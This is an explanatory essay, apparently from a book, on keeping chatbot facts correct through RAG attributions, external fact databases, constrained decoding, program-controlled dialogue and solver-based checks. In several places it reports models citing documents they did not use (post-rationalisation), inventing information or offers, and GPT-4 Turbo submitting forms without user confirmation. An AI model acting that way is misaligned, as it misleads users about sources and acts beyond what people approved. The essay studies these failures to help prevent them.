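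*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the model used the passage it cites. The paper calls a citation faithful if the model received the cited document and the document both supports the statement and causally influenced it. Suppose a model that has learned the capital of Germany receives a document stating that it is Berlin. The model may answer "Berlin" from its weights and then cite the document because it agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalisation. The user sees the same text as if the model had taken the answer from the document. The model may also cite a document about Berlin's nightlife merely because it contains the word "Berlin", even though that document doesn't support the answer.

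The highest rate of unfaithful citations they report is 57%, from an experiment with 2024 models. But some designs produce such citations whatever the model. If a system writes the answer first and searches for supporting documents afterwards, the documents can't have influenced the answer. Magesh and colleagues suspect that Westlaw's product did something similar. It sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case, perhaps because it added citations in a second pass and left out cases that Westlaw had flagged as no longer good law. If so, it left the claims that most needed checking without citations.

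One can test whether a model uses a document by changing the document. The shop's owner could put "45 days" in a copy of the policy and ask about the coat again. If the answer changes to 45, the model is using the policy. If the answer is still 60 and cites the copy, the number came from somewhere else. Removing the policy is a weaker test, because a model that had been using it may produce the same answer from its weights. Since replies vary from run to run, she should repeat the question several times with each version. The result holds only for the questions she tries.

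Software can ensure that the policy is in the prompt, but it can't force the model to rely on it. Wallat and colleagues worry most about law and medicine, where documents are complex and a user can't easily check whether a passage supports the answer. A customer can easily check a one-line returns policy, but whether the model used it still matters when the policy changes. If a model produces "30 days" from its weights and cites a policy with the same number, it will look reliable until the owner changes the policy to 60 days.

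## Can a language model keep its facts in a database instead of its weights?

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model the shop's new policy but leaves the old "30 days" in its weights, where it can still affect the reply. A more radical approach is to keep such facts out of the weights during training, so that the model has to look them up as it writes.

Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues built small models of this kind in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025). They changed "Large" to "Limited" in the title of the conference version (2026), and the usual name is now limited memory language model (LMLM). "Limited" refers to the memory in the weights.

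Earlier language models also used external memories. kNN-LM, from 2020, finds passages in its training text that resemble the current context and shifts its token probabilities towards the words that followed them. RETRO, from 2022, retrieves similar chunks of text and feeds them into the network's attention. Other designs store their memories as learned vectors that people can't read. Zhao and colleagues object that models like kNN-LM query the memory constantly, whatever kind of knowledge the next word requires. An LMLM should use its weights for language and general knowledge, and the database only for specific facts.

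### Napoleon's birthday

Generating "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769" requires the knowledge that people have birthdays and that a date can follow "born on". That knowledge belongs in the weights because it is useful in many other sentences. The date is useful only in sentences about Napoleon, so it goes into the database as a fact with three parts: an entity (Napoleon), a relation (birth date) and a value (August 15, 1769).

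The training text was about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, too much for people to mark up by hand. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the facts in a small sample. Because it was given each whole passage, it sometimes inserted a lookup that could not be worked out from the preceding words. A second model helped filter out these lookups. A third model, with 8 billion weights, was trained on the cleaned sample and marked the rest of the text. This produced 54.6 million facts.

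Each lookup stands in the training text just before the fact it supplies. With braces in place of the special markers, the sentence becomes:

Napoleon was born on {Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769} August 15, 1769.

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. For an LMLM, the loss is

L = −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

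where the sum runs over every token xₜ except those of the retrieved value and the marker that closes the lookup. The entity and the relation count, so the model learns what to ask for. The date inside the braces doesn't count, so memorising it brings no reward there. The date after the braces does count, but by then the model can simply copy it.

When the trained model reaches a point where a fact belongs, it generates an opening marker, an entity and a relation. The program then searches the database and inserts the value, and the model continues. The search is approximate because the program compares vectors, as in RAG, and returns the value of the fact with the highest cosine similarity. If that similarity is below 0.6, the program inserts "unknown" instead.

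An exact search would miss too much. The database has 8.5 million relations for 9.5 million entities, presumably because the same relation appears under many names. A query for "Birth Date" should find an entry filed under "Date of Birth". An approximate search can match the two, but it can also return the wrong fact.

### Two thirds of the claims unsupported

Zhao and colleagues trained models with 124 to 382 million weights and compared each with an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. They used two main tests of factual accuracy. FactScore splits generated biographies into single claims and measures the percentage that a trusted source supports. In T-REx, the model completes a statement such as "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ____", and is marked correct if the answer is among its first five words.

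| Model | Weights | FactScore | T-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 382 million | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| LMLM | 382 million | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| LMLM with the database switched off | 382 million | 12.8 | 38.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 34.0 | 60.5 |

The LMLM's FactScore of 31.9 came close to that of Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model about 18 times its size, but it is still poor. The biographies contained about 34 claims on average, of which about 23 were unsupported, so an editable database does not by itself make the replies true.

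The LMLM's biography of the footballer Ko Itakura shows two ways a claim can bypass the database. The model looked up the year he joined a club, the database returned the club name "Kawasaki Frontale", and the model wrote "2013". It also wrote, without looking anything up, that he decided to become a footballer after watching a match against a professional baseball club. Anyone who reads the log can see that neither claim came from the database, which an ordinary model's output wouldn't show, but a customer who sees only the finished text can't tell.

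An operator could restrict the model to queries that exactly match a database entry, but when Zhao and colleagues did this with constrained decoding, FactScore fell from 31.9 to 23.5. They think the database was too small for such a strict rule.

The comparison with RAG is inconclusive. An LMLM with 355 million weights scored 23.9 on FactScore, against 20.1 for a RAG system of the same size, but the RAG system scored higher on T-REx, 75.8 to 58.7. The RAG system used an off-the-shelf GPT-2, which had not been trained on the same text or trained to use retrieved passages. It had an advantage on T-REx because Wikipedia often contains the completed statement word for word.

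### Deleting Washington, D.C.

If facts are in a database, deleting one should make the model forget it. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a set of invented authors. After they deleted the entries for 5% of them, a statistical test could not distinguish the model's answers about those authors from the answers of a model that had never trained on them. The test gives one result for all the answers together, so it doesn't show whether any individual fact survived.

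Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, examined the released 382-million-weight LMLM fact by fact. They asked each question under three conditions:

1. The fact is in the database and the model can use the database.
2. The fact is gone, along with any copies under other names for the same entity and relation, but the model can still use the database.
3. The fact is gone and the model can't use the database.

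A right answer in the third condition must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the answer is right in the second condition and wrong in the third, something else in the database supplied the right answer.

If the entry "United States, Capital → Washington, D.C." is deleted, the database still contains "Government of United States, Seat of Government → Washington, D.C.", which the deletion procedure does not remove because its entity and relation are both different. When the model looks up the capital of the United States, the approximate search returns the nearest remaining entry. If that is the seat-of-government entry, the model still answers "Washington, D.C." If it is "United States, Largest City → New York City", the model no longer gives the deleted fact but wrongly answers "New York City".

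The audit covered 12,228 deletions (2,038 entries, each tested with six wordings of the question). With the database off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of cases, or about 14. With the database on, the share of deleted answers that survived depended on the database's other entries. It was 0.7% for the database that Zhao and colleagues released. For twelve small databases that Raeesi and Roed built, it ranged from 3.7% where each fact had a single entry to 13.6% where they had added other entries leading to the same answer.

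These percentages are hard to interpret because the model was not very accurate even before the deletions. It answered about 33% to 46% of the questions correctly with every fact in place, depending on the type of database. A question it already got wrong can't be used to tell whether a deletion worked. In the databases with added entries, accuracy fell from about 33% to 14%, so the model gave roughly two fifths as many correct answers after the deletions as before.

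That average combines very different results. With the database of countries with added entries, the model returned the deleted answer about 35% of the time. It never did so with the corresponding database of politicians, but its score there had been almost zero from the start.

The search settings probably made the problem worse. Raeesi and Roed kept the threshold of 0.6, but when no entry reached it, their program returned the closest one. An operator whose program returned "unknown" instead might see fewer deleted answers, though the audit did not measure how many fewer.

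The 0.11% is encouraging, but the weights may still hold some facts. In the earlier test, the same kind of model completed 38.5% of the T-REx statements with the database off, though some of those are easy to guess because few words can follow "is an Indian". In the audit's example of the third condition, the lookup returned "unknown", which may also have made the model less likely to answer. The audit did not test an ordinary model of the same size on the same questions, so we can't tell how far 0.11% is below the usual rate.

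The 0.7% result for the released database is four answers out of 600, from 100 facts. Raeesi and Roed list an audit of all 54.6 million facts as future work. They also suggest deleting every entry whose similarity to the target exceeds a threshold. This would remove the entry for the seat of government, but it could easily remove the one for the largest city as well.

Suppose the clothes shop has an entry for its return period and another for its exchange period, both "30 days". If the owner deletes the first, a customer who asks about returns may still be told "30 days", from the second entry. Changing the first entry to "60 days" should be safer than deleting it, because the corrected entry is still the closest match.

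### Queries that nobody can read

A fact with three parts can hold only a little information. The shop's policy, "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt", becomes "shop, return period → 30 days", and the receipt requirement needs its own entry, which the model might not look up.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, July 2026) loosened this format. Its database holds short stretches of text copied word for word from documents, each linked to its source. The model generates a single marker instead of writing out an entity and a relation, and the program uses the network's internal vector at that marker as the query.

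During training, another language model writes a question for each marked fact, such as "When was Stefan Gierowski born?" The network turns the question into a vector q and the marker in the document into a vector f. An extra term in the loss rewards the network for matching the two:

−log( e^(f·q/τ) / Σ e^(f·qₖ/τ) )

The sum runs over all the questions qₖ in the current batch, and τ (tau) is a temperature. The fraction has the same form as the formula for token probabilities, but here the model picks the right question instead of the next word. The network also learns the reverse match, from question to marker. The tokens of the fact still don't count towards the ordinary part of the loss.

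The largest Co-LMLM has 360 million weights and was trained mainly on 90 billion tokens of educational web pages. The table compares it with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same text. It gives the percentage of correct answers on three sets of questions: general trivia, questions about obscure subjects, and SimpleQA Verified, which has 1,000 difficult factual questions.

| System | TriviaQA | PopQA (obscure subjects) | SimpleQA Verified |
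|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 18.6 | 18.9 | 1.3 |
| Ordinary model with RAG | 42.5 | 33.9 | 15.3 |
| Co-LMLM | 36.9 | 50.6 | 21.7 |
| Co-LMLM with the database off | 9.2 | 17.3 | 0.5 |
| Co-LMLM with RAG | 48.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 |

Co-LMLM did better than RAG on two of the three sets, and combining them did best on all three. Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is in line with GPT-4o mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5. That score is remarkable for such a small model, but the comparison is not like for like, because the benchmark is meant to test what models know without a database. Declining to answer also earns no credit in the score.

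Co-LMLM remains weak at long texts. Its FactScore was 33.3, higher than the ordinary model's 11.9, but two thirds of its claims about people's lives were still unsupported.

The error analysis is more promising. Feldman and colleagues checked 100 of the questions about obscure subjects, of which Co-LMLM got 45 wrong. It retrieved the wrong text in 32 of these cases, never looked up the relevant fact in 12, and retrieved the answer but failed to use it in only one. A model that nearly always uses what it retrieves would avoid much of the trouble RAG has with a model's older knowledge. Many of the remaining errors are ordinary search problems. For example, when asked who wrote *Rage*, Co-LMLM retrieved Bob Woodward, who wrote a book of that name, but the question was about Jonathan Kellerman's.

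Despite these gains, Co-LMLM is harder to audit than the original LMLM. An auditor can read the original's queries, such as "Ko Itakura, Birth Date", but Co-LMLM's queries are lists of numbers. She can still read the returned text and open its source. Feldman and colleagues also trained a version that writes its queries as plain questions, but it scored only 7.5% on SimpleQA Verified and took about 13 times as long to form each query.

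Deletion may become harder too, because a fact that appears in 500 documents can have 500 entries in Co-LMLM's database, each worded slightly differently. The database has about 240 million entries from Wikipedia alone, and 2.2 billion with the web pages included. Like the first LMLM, Co-LMLM passed the test of forgetting invented authors, but real facts are scattered much more widely. Co-LMLM would need an audit like Raeesi and Roed's on a database of that size.

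### From 360 million weights to a frontier model

Nothing in the method obviously prevents a developer from using it in a frontier model. The developer would have to mark up the text and add a term to the loss, but training is otherwise much the same. The small models also lost little general ability. On five tests of language understanding and common sense, the larger Co-LMLM averaged 55.1%, compared with 55.0% for the ordinary model.

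But these models are tiny. Qwen3-235B, which generated 80 different texts about Richard Feynman, has more than 600 times as many weights. Feldman and colleagues leave larger-scale training to future work, and there are reasons to think keeping facts out of the weights will get harder with size.

The markup misses some facts. In a check of 25 Wikipedia articles, it missed 19 of 723 facts, or 2.6%. If a fact appears 1,000 times in the training text and the misses are random, about 26 copies count towards the loss in the normal way. A large model might learn the fact from those copies, though a small one may not. The markup instructions also deliberately exclude the best-known facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France", because nobody needs to look them up. These facts stay in the weights, so changing the database won't remove them.

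Frontier models also go through post-training, which changes the network's internal vectors, while the vectors in the database come from the network before that change. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the database after post-training is an unsolved problem. The developer could recompute billions of entries after every round, but this would take a lot of computation, and post-training might still teach the model to answer without a lookup.

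It is also unclear how well such a model would handle harder reasoning. A model with few facts in its weights may fail to look up a fact it needs, just as a doctor who doesn't remember that two drugs can interact may not think to check. The tests above mostly require one fact at a time, so they provide little evidence about this. Zhao and colleagues treat questions that combine several facts as outside the scope of their method and consider RAG better suited to them.

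Developers would also have to show that the method beats a large ordinary model with RAG. Since a large model already answers many questions correctly without help, the strongest argument for the method is probably control over facts, but both teams tested only deletion. The shop's owner would want to see someone change thousands of entries in the database of a large, post-trained model, ask about each in many wordings, and count how often the model still gives the old value.

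## What is guaranteed when a neural network only selects approved content?

A model that looks up facts in a database can still write a sentence that no entry supports. An operator can prevent this by having the network choose only from approved replies. Google did this on a large scale with Smart Reply, a feature of its email app Inbox that suggested short answers users could send with one tap.

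*Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes a network trained on emails and their replies. It predicted replies token by token, as today's language models do, so it could have written anything. But a reply can be common in real email and still be unfit to suggest, like the paper's examples "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone". Banning rude words would not catch "Leave me alone", because each of its words is harmless.

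The researchers therefore made the network score only the replies on a fixed list, R. For an incoming message o, the best suggestion was

r\* = the reply r in R with the highest P(r | o)

Smart Reply's developers compiled R, the list of approved responses, mostly with software, starting from a few million sentences that occurred often in users' emails. Every suggestion was guaranteed to come from this list, whichever network selected it. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (2017) introduced a different, faster network, but the guarantee still held because the list was still fixed. The guarantee would have held equally for a carelessly compiled list. Smart Reply users read each suggestion before sending it, a safeguard that a shop's chatbot lacks.

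### A tree of permitted replies

Scoring millions of replies one by one takes too long when an email has to arrive promptly. Kannan and colleagues stored the list as a prefix tree, in which replies with the same opening share a branch. Suppose the clothes shop has three replies:

- Yes, you can return it.
- Yes, we deliver on Saturdays.
- No, the return period is over.

The tree permits only "Yes" and "No" as the first word, and only "you" and "we" after "Yes". The program discards every other continuation, so the network can't produce "Yes, for store credit", however high a probability it assigns to those words.

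Picking the most probable permitted token at each step can lead to a bad choice. Suppose the network gives "No" a probability of 0.4 and "Yes" a probability of 0.6, because "Yes" is likely to be followed by text about store credit, which isn't permitted. The more probable of the two permitted endings after "Yes" has a probability of only 0.01, while the permitted ending after "No" has a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole reply is then 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for "Yes" and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for "No". A program that picks "Yes" first therefore produces a reply that is 60 times less probable, according to the network, than the "No" reply.

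Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the best openings at every step. Kannan and colleagues report that Smart Reply found the same best reply as a full scoring of the list 93% of the time with 16 openings and 99% with 128. In the remaining cases, the search still returned a reply from the list, so a poor search can make the suggestions worse but can't produce an unapproved reply.

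### Blocking the other numbers

Constrained decoding can apply the same kind of block to part of a reply. Suppose the shop's model has written "Returns are accepted within", and the next token has to be a number. The model gives "30" a probability of 0.5, "60" a probability of 0.3 and "14" a probability of 0.2. The store permits only "30". Let C(w) be 1 if the store permits token w and 0 if it doesn't. The new probability of each token is

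P′(w) = P(w) C(w) / Σ P(v) C(v)

The sum in the denominator is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.5. The new probability of "30" is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the other two probabilities are exactly zero.

If the owner changes the entry to 60, the same calculation gives "60" a probability of 0.3/0.3 = 1, although the model's own probability for "30" is still higher. Unlike an instruction or further training, this method guarantees that her correction takes effect at once in every reply that reaches this point, and it requires no change to the weights.

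The guarantee applies only at the position where the program applies the block. If the rest of the sentence is free, the model can continue "30 days, or longer if you have lost the receipt". It can also avoid the position by writing "about two months". To prevent both, the program must also fix the surrounding words, which turns the sentence into a template.

A permitted number can also be the answer to a different question. Suppose the store holds 30 days for returns and 14 days for exchanges, and the program permits any number in the store. The probabilities are now 0.5/0.7 ≈ 0.71 for "30" and 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.29 for "14". If the program samples from these probabilities, nearly three in ten customers who ask about returns will read "14 days", which is the shop's figure for exchanges. The program could permit only the returns figure, but it would first have to classify the question as one about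 returns.

### Chains of facts and exact quotations

*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) uses a prefix tree for chains of facts from a knowledge graph, a database of links such as "Alice, married to, Bob". The software starts from the people or things in the question, collects every chain of links up to a set length, and stores the chains as text in the tree. As the model writes a chain, the software blocks any token that would not continue a stored one, so the chain can't contain a link that the graph lacks.

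The paper's claim of "zero reasoning hallucination" refers to these chains. Once the model has finished a chain, the program stops blocking tokens and the model freely writes a tentative answer. A larger model then reads several chains with their tentative answers and writes the final answer, also freely. The graph therefore guarantees that the links in a chain exist, but not that the conclusion follows from them. In an example from Luo and colleagues, Alice is married to Bob and Bob is the father of Charlie, so Alice could be Charlie's mother. Both links may be correct, but Charlie may be Bob's child from an earlier marriage.

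A simpler way to enforce exact quotation is for the program to number the sentences of the returns policy. The model outputs only a number, and the program copies that sentence into the reply with a link to the page. The words are certain to match the document as it stood when the program copied them, and the customer can check where they came from. If the model outputs a number that matches no sentence, the program can reject it.

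Approved content can still mislead if the model quotes too little of it. If the model may choose any run of words, it can quote "Returns are accepted within 30 days" from a sentence that ends "with a receipt". It could also quote "accept returns of sale items" from "We do not accept returns of sale items". Requiring whole sentences prevents both errors, but the next sentence may still contain an exception. Quoting the full policy is safest, but the customer then has to work out how it applies to her purchase. The guarantee doesn't cover any explanation the model adds around the quotation.

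### The model reads and the program decides

All these methods limit what a network can write, but a chatbot that takes orders, books appointments or starts refunds also needs limits on what it does. Many developers now let a language model interpret the message and leave the next step to an ordinary program.

Woebot used language models only to sort messages, and its software checked the models' output before using it, according to Gallagher and Srinivasan. Such a check can reject a category that doesn't exist, but it can't easily detect an existing category that is wrong for the message.

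Dialogflow CX, Google's product for building chatbots, lets developers choose how much of a conversation to leave to a language model. Google Cloud's *Generative versus deterministic* explains that every Dialogflow CX chatbot uses a language model to work out what the user wants. In a deterministic flow, the developer writes all the replies and defines the paths the conversation can take. In a playbook, the developer writes instructions in plain language and a model conducts the conversation. Developers can also add generated replies to a flow, using a generator at a chosen point or a generative fallback when a message matches none of the expected intentions.

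Switching on the fallback means that the chatbot no longer has a closed reply set. The fallback is appealing because it handles messages that nobody foresaw, but those are the messages for which the developer has no approved answer. A generative question-and-answer feature probably caused a similar problem in Tessa. For deterministic flows, Google Cloud promises complete control "once intention is established". This is a fair description, but most of the remaining risk lies in establishing the intention correctly.

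CALM, a system from the software company Rasa, separates the two jobs in a similar way. The language model turns each message into commands from a short list, such as starting a flow, filling in a value or cancelling. A program carries out the commands by following a flow that the developer wrote. For the coat, the commands might start the returns flow and record 40 days. The model can't add a step to the flow, but it can mistakenly start the delivery flow or record 14 days instead of 40. Replies normally come from templates, though the developer can let a model rephrase them.

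### One return request in Genie

Genie lets developers control a chatbot's decisions by filling in worksheets, so they do not have to draw every path through a conversation (Joshi, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets*). A worksheet lists the information the chatbot needs, the conditions under which it needs each item, and what to do once it has them. Customers can supply the items in any order.

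Suppose the shop has a returns worksheet with fields for the item, the days since purchase and the receipt. The developer has attached a rule to the days field. If the number is above 30, the chatbot says "Your purchase is outside our 30-day return period" and closes the worksheet. A customer writes, "I bought a coat 40 days ago. How long do I have to return it?"

| Step | Carried out by | What happens to the request |
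|---|---|---|
| Interpret the message | Language model | It opens a returns worksheet, enters "coat" and 40, and notes the question about the return period. |
| Turn the question into a database query | Language model | It writes a query for the return period. |
| Run the query and update the worksheet | Program, with a language model for searches in free text | It finds 30 days. |
| Decide what to do | Program | It chooses to report the 30 days and, under the developer's rule, to say that the purchase is outside the period. |
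| Word the reply | Language model | It writes the message that the customer reads. |

The program always deals with the customer's question before asking for anything. It passes its decisions to the last step as formal acts, such as REPORT, SAY, ASK and CONFIRM. Given the same worksheet, it always chooses the same acts, and a developer can read the code that chooses them.

The guarantee does not cover the final wording. Joshi and colleagues write that the acts cause the model to generate a deterministic response, but they ran this step at a temperature of 0.7, so the words can vary. The model is also only instructed to keep to the acts, and nothing forces it to do so. It may write "Sorry, you had 30 days, so it's too late to return the coat" and then offer store credit. The shop could prevent this by sending the developer's SAY sentence directly to the customer and using templates for the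 other acts, though the replies would sound stiffer.

### Genie against GPT-4 Turbo

In a study with 62 people, Joshi and colleagues compared Genie with a chatbot run by GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model in early 2024. Genie used the same model for its neural steps. In the other chatbot, the model managed the conversation itself, using the full instructions and the same tools for searching the data. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the user completed the task.

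| Task | GPT-4 Turbo alone | Genie |
|---|---|---|
| Booking a restaurant | 54.5 | 91.6 |
| Submitting a request to university student services | 0.0 | 80.0 |
| Enrolling in courses | 10.0 | 80.0 |

Each figure comes from only about ten conversations, so one more success would have moved it by roughly ten points, but the gaps on the last two tasks are too large to be luck. GPT-4 Turbo on its own made up information in 16 of 31 conversations, and it sometimes submitted a form without asking the user to confirm. Current models follow long instructions much better, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

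The StarV2 benchmark tests whether a system chooses the right next action in conversations about banking, travel directions and trivia. Genie scored between 82.5 and 92.7 out of 100, depending on the subject. GPT-4 Turbo scored between 42.7 and 82.5 when it read the procedure and chose the actions itself.

Genie's program followed its rules without exception, but the researchers judged only 89.2% of its acts in the user study to be correct. The errors probably came from the previous step, in which the language model interpreted users' messages. The model interpreted 91.4% of their content correctly, and the program applied its rules to whatever the model had recorded. If the model records "40 days" as "14 days", the program will follow its rules and wrongly tell the customer that she can go ahead.

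Most of the misreadings concerned users' questions. In the student services task, 43% of the errors came from queries that were missing, wrong or sent to an irrelevant source. In another 14%, the model changed an old worksheet when it should have opened a new one. Genie reduces the damage by restating its interpretation of the question and asking the user to confirm it before acting. A customer who reads "You bought the coat 14 days ago, is that right?" can correct the number if she notices that it is wrong.

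None of the user study's four measures shows how often the final wording departed from the chosen acts. That figure would be the most important one for a shop worried about invented offers.

### Valid steps down the wrong branch

The effects of a misreading are easier to see in a flowchart. In *FloCA*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a chatbot that guides people through troubleshooting flowcharts for cars and laptops. A program holds the flowchart and moves only along its arrows. A language model picks the arrow that matches the user's answer and turns the text of the next box into a message.

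FloCA was tested in 484 conversations with a user simulated by another language model. Using GPT-5, it went through all the required boxes in the right order in 90.9% of conversations. When GPT-5 received the whole flowchart as text and chose the path itself, the figure was 79.3%. The program helped even a strong model, but it did not prevent every failure.

Misread answers sent FloCA down a wrong branch in about 8% of conversations with GPT-5 and 16% with the weaker Llama 3.3. Zou and colleagues sorted GPT-5's misreadings into three types:

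- In 48% of cases, the answer was clear and the model misunderstood it. A user said that a fuse link did not appear to have blown, and the model chose "yes, it has blown".
- In 40%, the answer was vague or indirect. Asked to check for a blown link, a user replied that he could check and had done it before. The model took this as a "yes" to the question of whether the link had blown.
- In 12%, a negative question caused the confusion. Asked whether nothing was showing on the screen, a user wrote that he did not see anything. This means "yes", but the model chose "no".

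The second type is partly caused by the wording of the question. A user can answer "Can you check if a fusible link has blown?" with "Yes, I can check that", which doesn't reveal whether the link has blown. The chatbot should have asked again. A developer could also change the question to "Has the link blown?" and offer "Yes" and "No" buttons, so that the model wouldn't have to interpret a typed reply.

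Small error rates add up along a path. If the model misreads 2% of answers, a flowchart with five questions will send about 9.6% of users down a wrong branch (1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.096). FloCA only moves forward, so it can't return users to an earlier question, even if they say they answered it wrongly.

In another test of FloCA, the program guaranteed that each step was valid, but the model still had to choose the correct path. The test used Chinese flowcharts from subjects absent from the training examples. A small Llama model trained to follow flowcharts by itself gave an empty answer or named a nonexistent box in 48% of cases. This never happened with FloCA's program, whichever model it used. Every step was valid with both DeepSeek-R1 and a Llama model of the same small size, but FloCA followed the correct path in 83% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1 and only 29% with the Llama model.

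### Skipped questions and wrong procedures

When a language model runs a procedure by itself, the conversation can go wrong even if every sentence the model writes is true. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues call this procedural hallucination in *DIALFORK* (2026). They distinguish four kinds: following the procedure for a different task, taking steps in the wrong order or skipping them, pursuing a different goal, and letting a side goal interfere. In one of their examples, a user wants to view a flat. The chatbot asks for his name, then says it has booked the viewing, without asking which flat he means.

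To study such failures, they simulated 2,134 conversations that followed a procedure. They then reran each one 16 times, at some point telling the chatbot to go wrong. The data can be used to test software that looks for departures from a procedure, but it can't show how often deployed chatbots depart from theirs, because these failures were deliberate.

Their simplest detectors learn which kinds of turn usually follow each other and raise an alarm at an unlikely turn. They flagged 93% to 95% of the altered conversations, but also 12% to 16% of the correct ones. If 20 of a shop's 1,000 daily conversations departed from the procedure, a detector with the lower rates would catch about 19 of them and raise about 118 false alarms, so only about one alarm in seven would be real. Language models given the complete conversation but not the procedure did worse, flagging 72% to 83% of the altered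 conversations.

A program that controls the steps makes some of this detection unnecessary. Genie's program won't submit a form while a required field is empty, so it can't book a viewing without a specified flat. It also has no goals that could interfere. But if the language model misreads the customer's request, the program can run the wrong procedure from start to finish. Burdisso and colleagues list this as one of their four kinds of failure.

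### Rules that a model writes in advance

Someone still has to write the rules, and a language model can help with that before the chatbot is deployed. *CoDial* (Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to convert an expert's diagram of the dialogue flow into code in Colang, a language for controlling chatbots. People can read the code, correct it by hand, or ask the model to revise it.

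The researchers tested CoDial on STAR, a collection of conversations in which people played the chatbot and followed set procedures. CoDial scored 58.5 out of 100 for choosing the next action, compared with 53.5 for a system that left the choice to a language model. When the researchers removed the code that chooses actions and let CoDial's own model decide, the score fell to 47.4. CoDial fell short of 100 partly because the people in STAR did not always close conversations or turn down requests in the same way.

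The code still calls a language model while the chatbot is running. The model extracts values such as a departure time from the conversation, judges conditions written in plain language, and chooses an action when no rule applies, which accounted for about a quarter of all actions. About a quarter of CoDial's calls to outside services, such as those that complete a booking, were wrong. The replies come from templates, so the model can pick an unsuitable one but has little room to invent an offer.

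The quality of the generated code depended heavily on the guidance the model received. When the model had only the language's documentation and the diagram, CoDial scored 36.6. Detailed instructions on how to structure the code raised the score to 56.1, and a round of revisions brought it to the final 58.5. One model's code did not work until the researchers repaired it by hand. Shayanfar and colleagues found that a model's first draft of the rules needs to be read before it is deployed.

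The shop could go further and use the model only to draft the chatbot's script. It could ask the model for 200 ways customers might ask about returns, patterns to recognise them, and a short function that takes the days since purchase and whether the customer has a receipt, and returns one of the approved replies. An employee would read and correct all of this, and the finished chatbot would run without a neural network. It would have the same guarantees as a chatbot scripted by hand, because those guarantees don't depend on who or what wrote the first draft. The model could also improve coverage, which has always taken the most work in scripting, by suggesting unusual wordings.

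The function is small enough for the employee to test every possible input instead of a sample. With 0 to 365 days and a receipt or no receipt, there are 366 × 2 = 732 inputs. A computer can run them all in under a second, and she can check that the reply changes exactly between day 30 and day 31. This proves that the function is right for every purchase in the past year. But the function needs an exact number of days, so if a customer writes that she bought her coat "just over a month ago", the chatbot has to ask her for the date.

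## Can a generated reply be checked before it is sent?

The shop's function for returns has only 732 possible inputs, so a computer can test them all. Nobody can test every draft a language model might write, but an operator can hold each draft until it passes a check. In WikiChat, a language model does the checking, and it can be wrong. Amazon sells a check that gets its verdict from a solver, a program that proves whether a statement follows from a set of rules.

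### The returns policy in logic

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, made its Automated Reasoning checks generally available in August 2025. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how they work. The shop would go through three steps:

1. Before the chatbot goes live, language models translate the policy into variables and rules. The shop needs three variables: days (a whole number), receipt (true or false) and returnable (true or false). The policy "Returns are accepted within 30 days with a receipt" becomes the rule (days ≤ 30 and receipt) ⇒ returnable, where ⇒ means "if … then". People can inspect the rule, test it and correct it.
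2. When the chatbot has drafted a reply, language models translate the conversation into premises and a conclusion. If a customer bought her coat 40 days ago and the draft says that it is too late to return it, the premise is "days = 40" and the conclusion is "not returnable".
3. The solver tests the conclusion against the rules and the premises. The result is Valid if the conclusion must be true, Invalid if it must be false, and Satisfiable if it could be either. If the premises themselves contradict the rules, the result is Impossible.

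For the coat, the result is Satisfiable because the policy, read strictly, doesn't cover a return on day 40. The shop's owner has to add the "only if":

returnable ⇒ (days ≤ 30 and receipt)

| What the customer has written | Draft reply | Result with "if" | Result with "if" and "only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought 40 days ago | "It's too late to return it." | Satisfiable | Valid |
| Bought 40 days ago | "Yes, you can return it." | Satisfiable | Invalid |
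| Bought 20 days ago, has the receipt | "Yes, you can return it." | Valid | Valid |
| Bought 20 days ago | "Yes, you can return it." | Satisfiable | Satisfiable |

In the last row, the customer hasn't mentioned a receipt. The solver returns one scenario in which the draft is right and one in which it is wrong, and they differ only in whether the customer has the receipt. A program can pass both scenarios back to the language model, which can then write "Yes, if you have the receipt". AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results* has a similar example, in which a reply says an employee can take parental leave but doesn't mention the form she has to submit.

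A solver is most useful when several rules interact. In an example from An and colleagues, a senior citizen with $35.40 asks whether that is enough to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot says no. With the usual senior discount, entry costs $35.75. But the park also sells credits below their face value. Using them reduces the discount, but a senior who buys $15 of credit still pays only $35.34 in total. The solver found this option, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both judged the chatbot's answer correct.

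### A correct proof about the wrong purchase

The proof is reliable only if both translations are correct. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* says that the translation of a reply may contain errors because language models produce it, and that the solver's step is sound if the translation is correct.

Suppose the customer writes that she bought the coat six weeks ago and has the receipt, and the model records "days = 6". The draft tells her she can return it. The solver then correctly proves that the shop takes back a coat bought six days ago. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* warns that "2 years" can similarly become 2 in a field that counts months, and advises developers to describe the unit of every variable.

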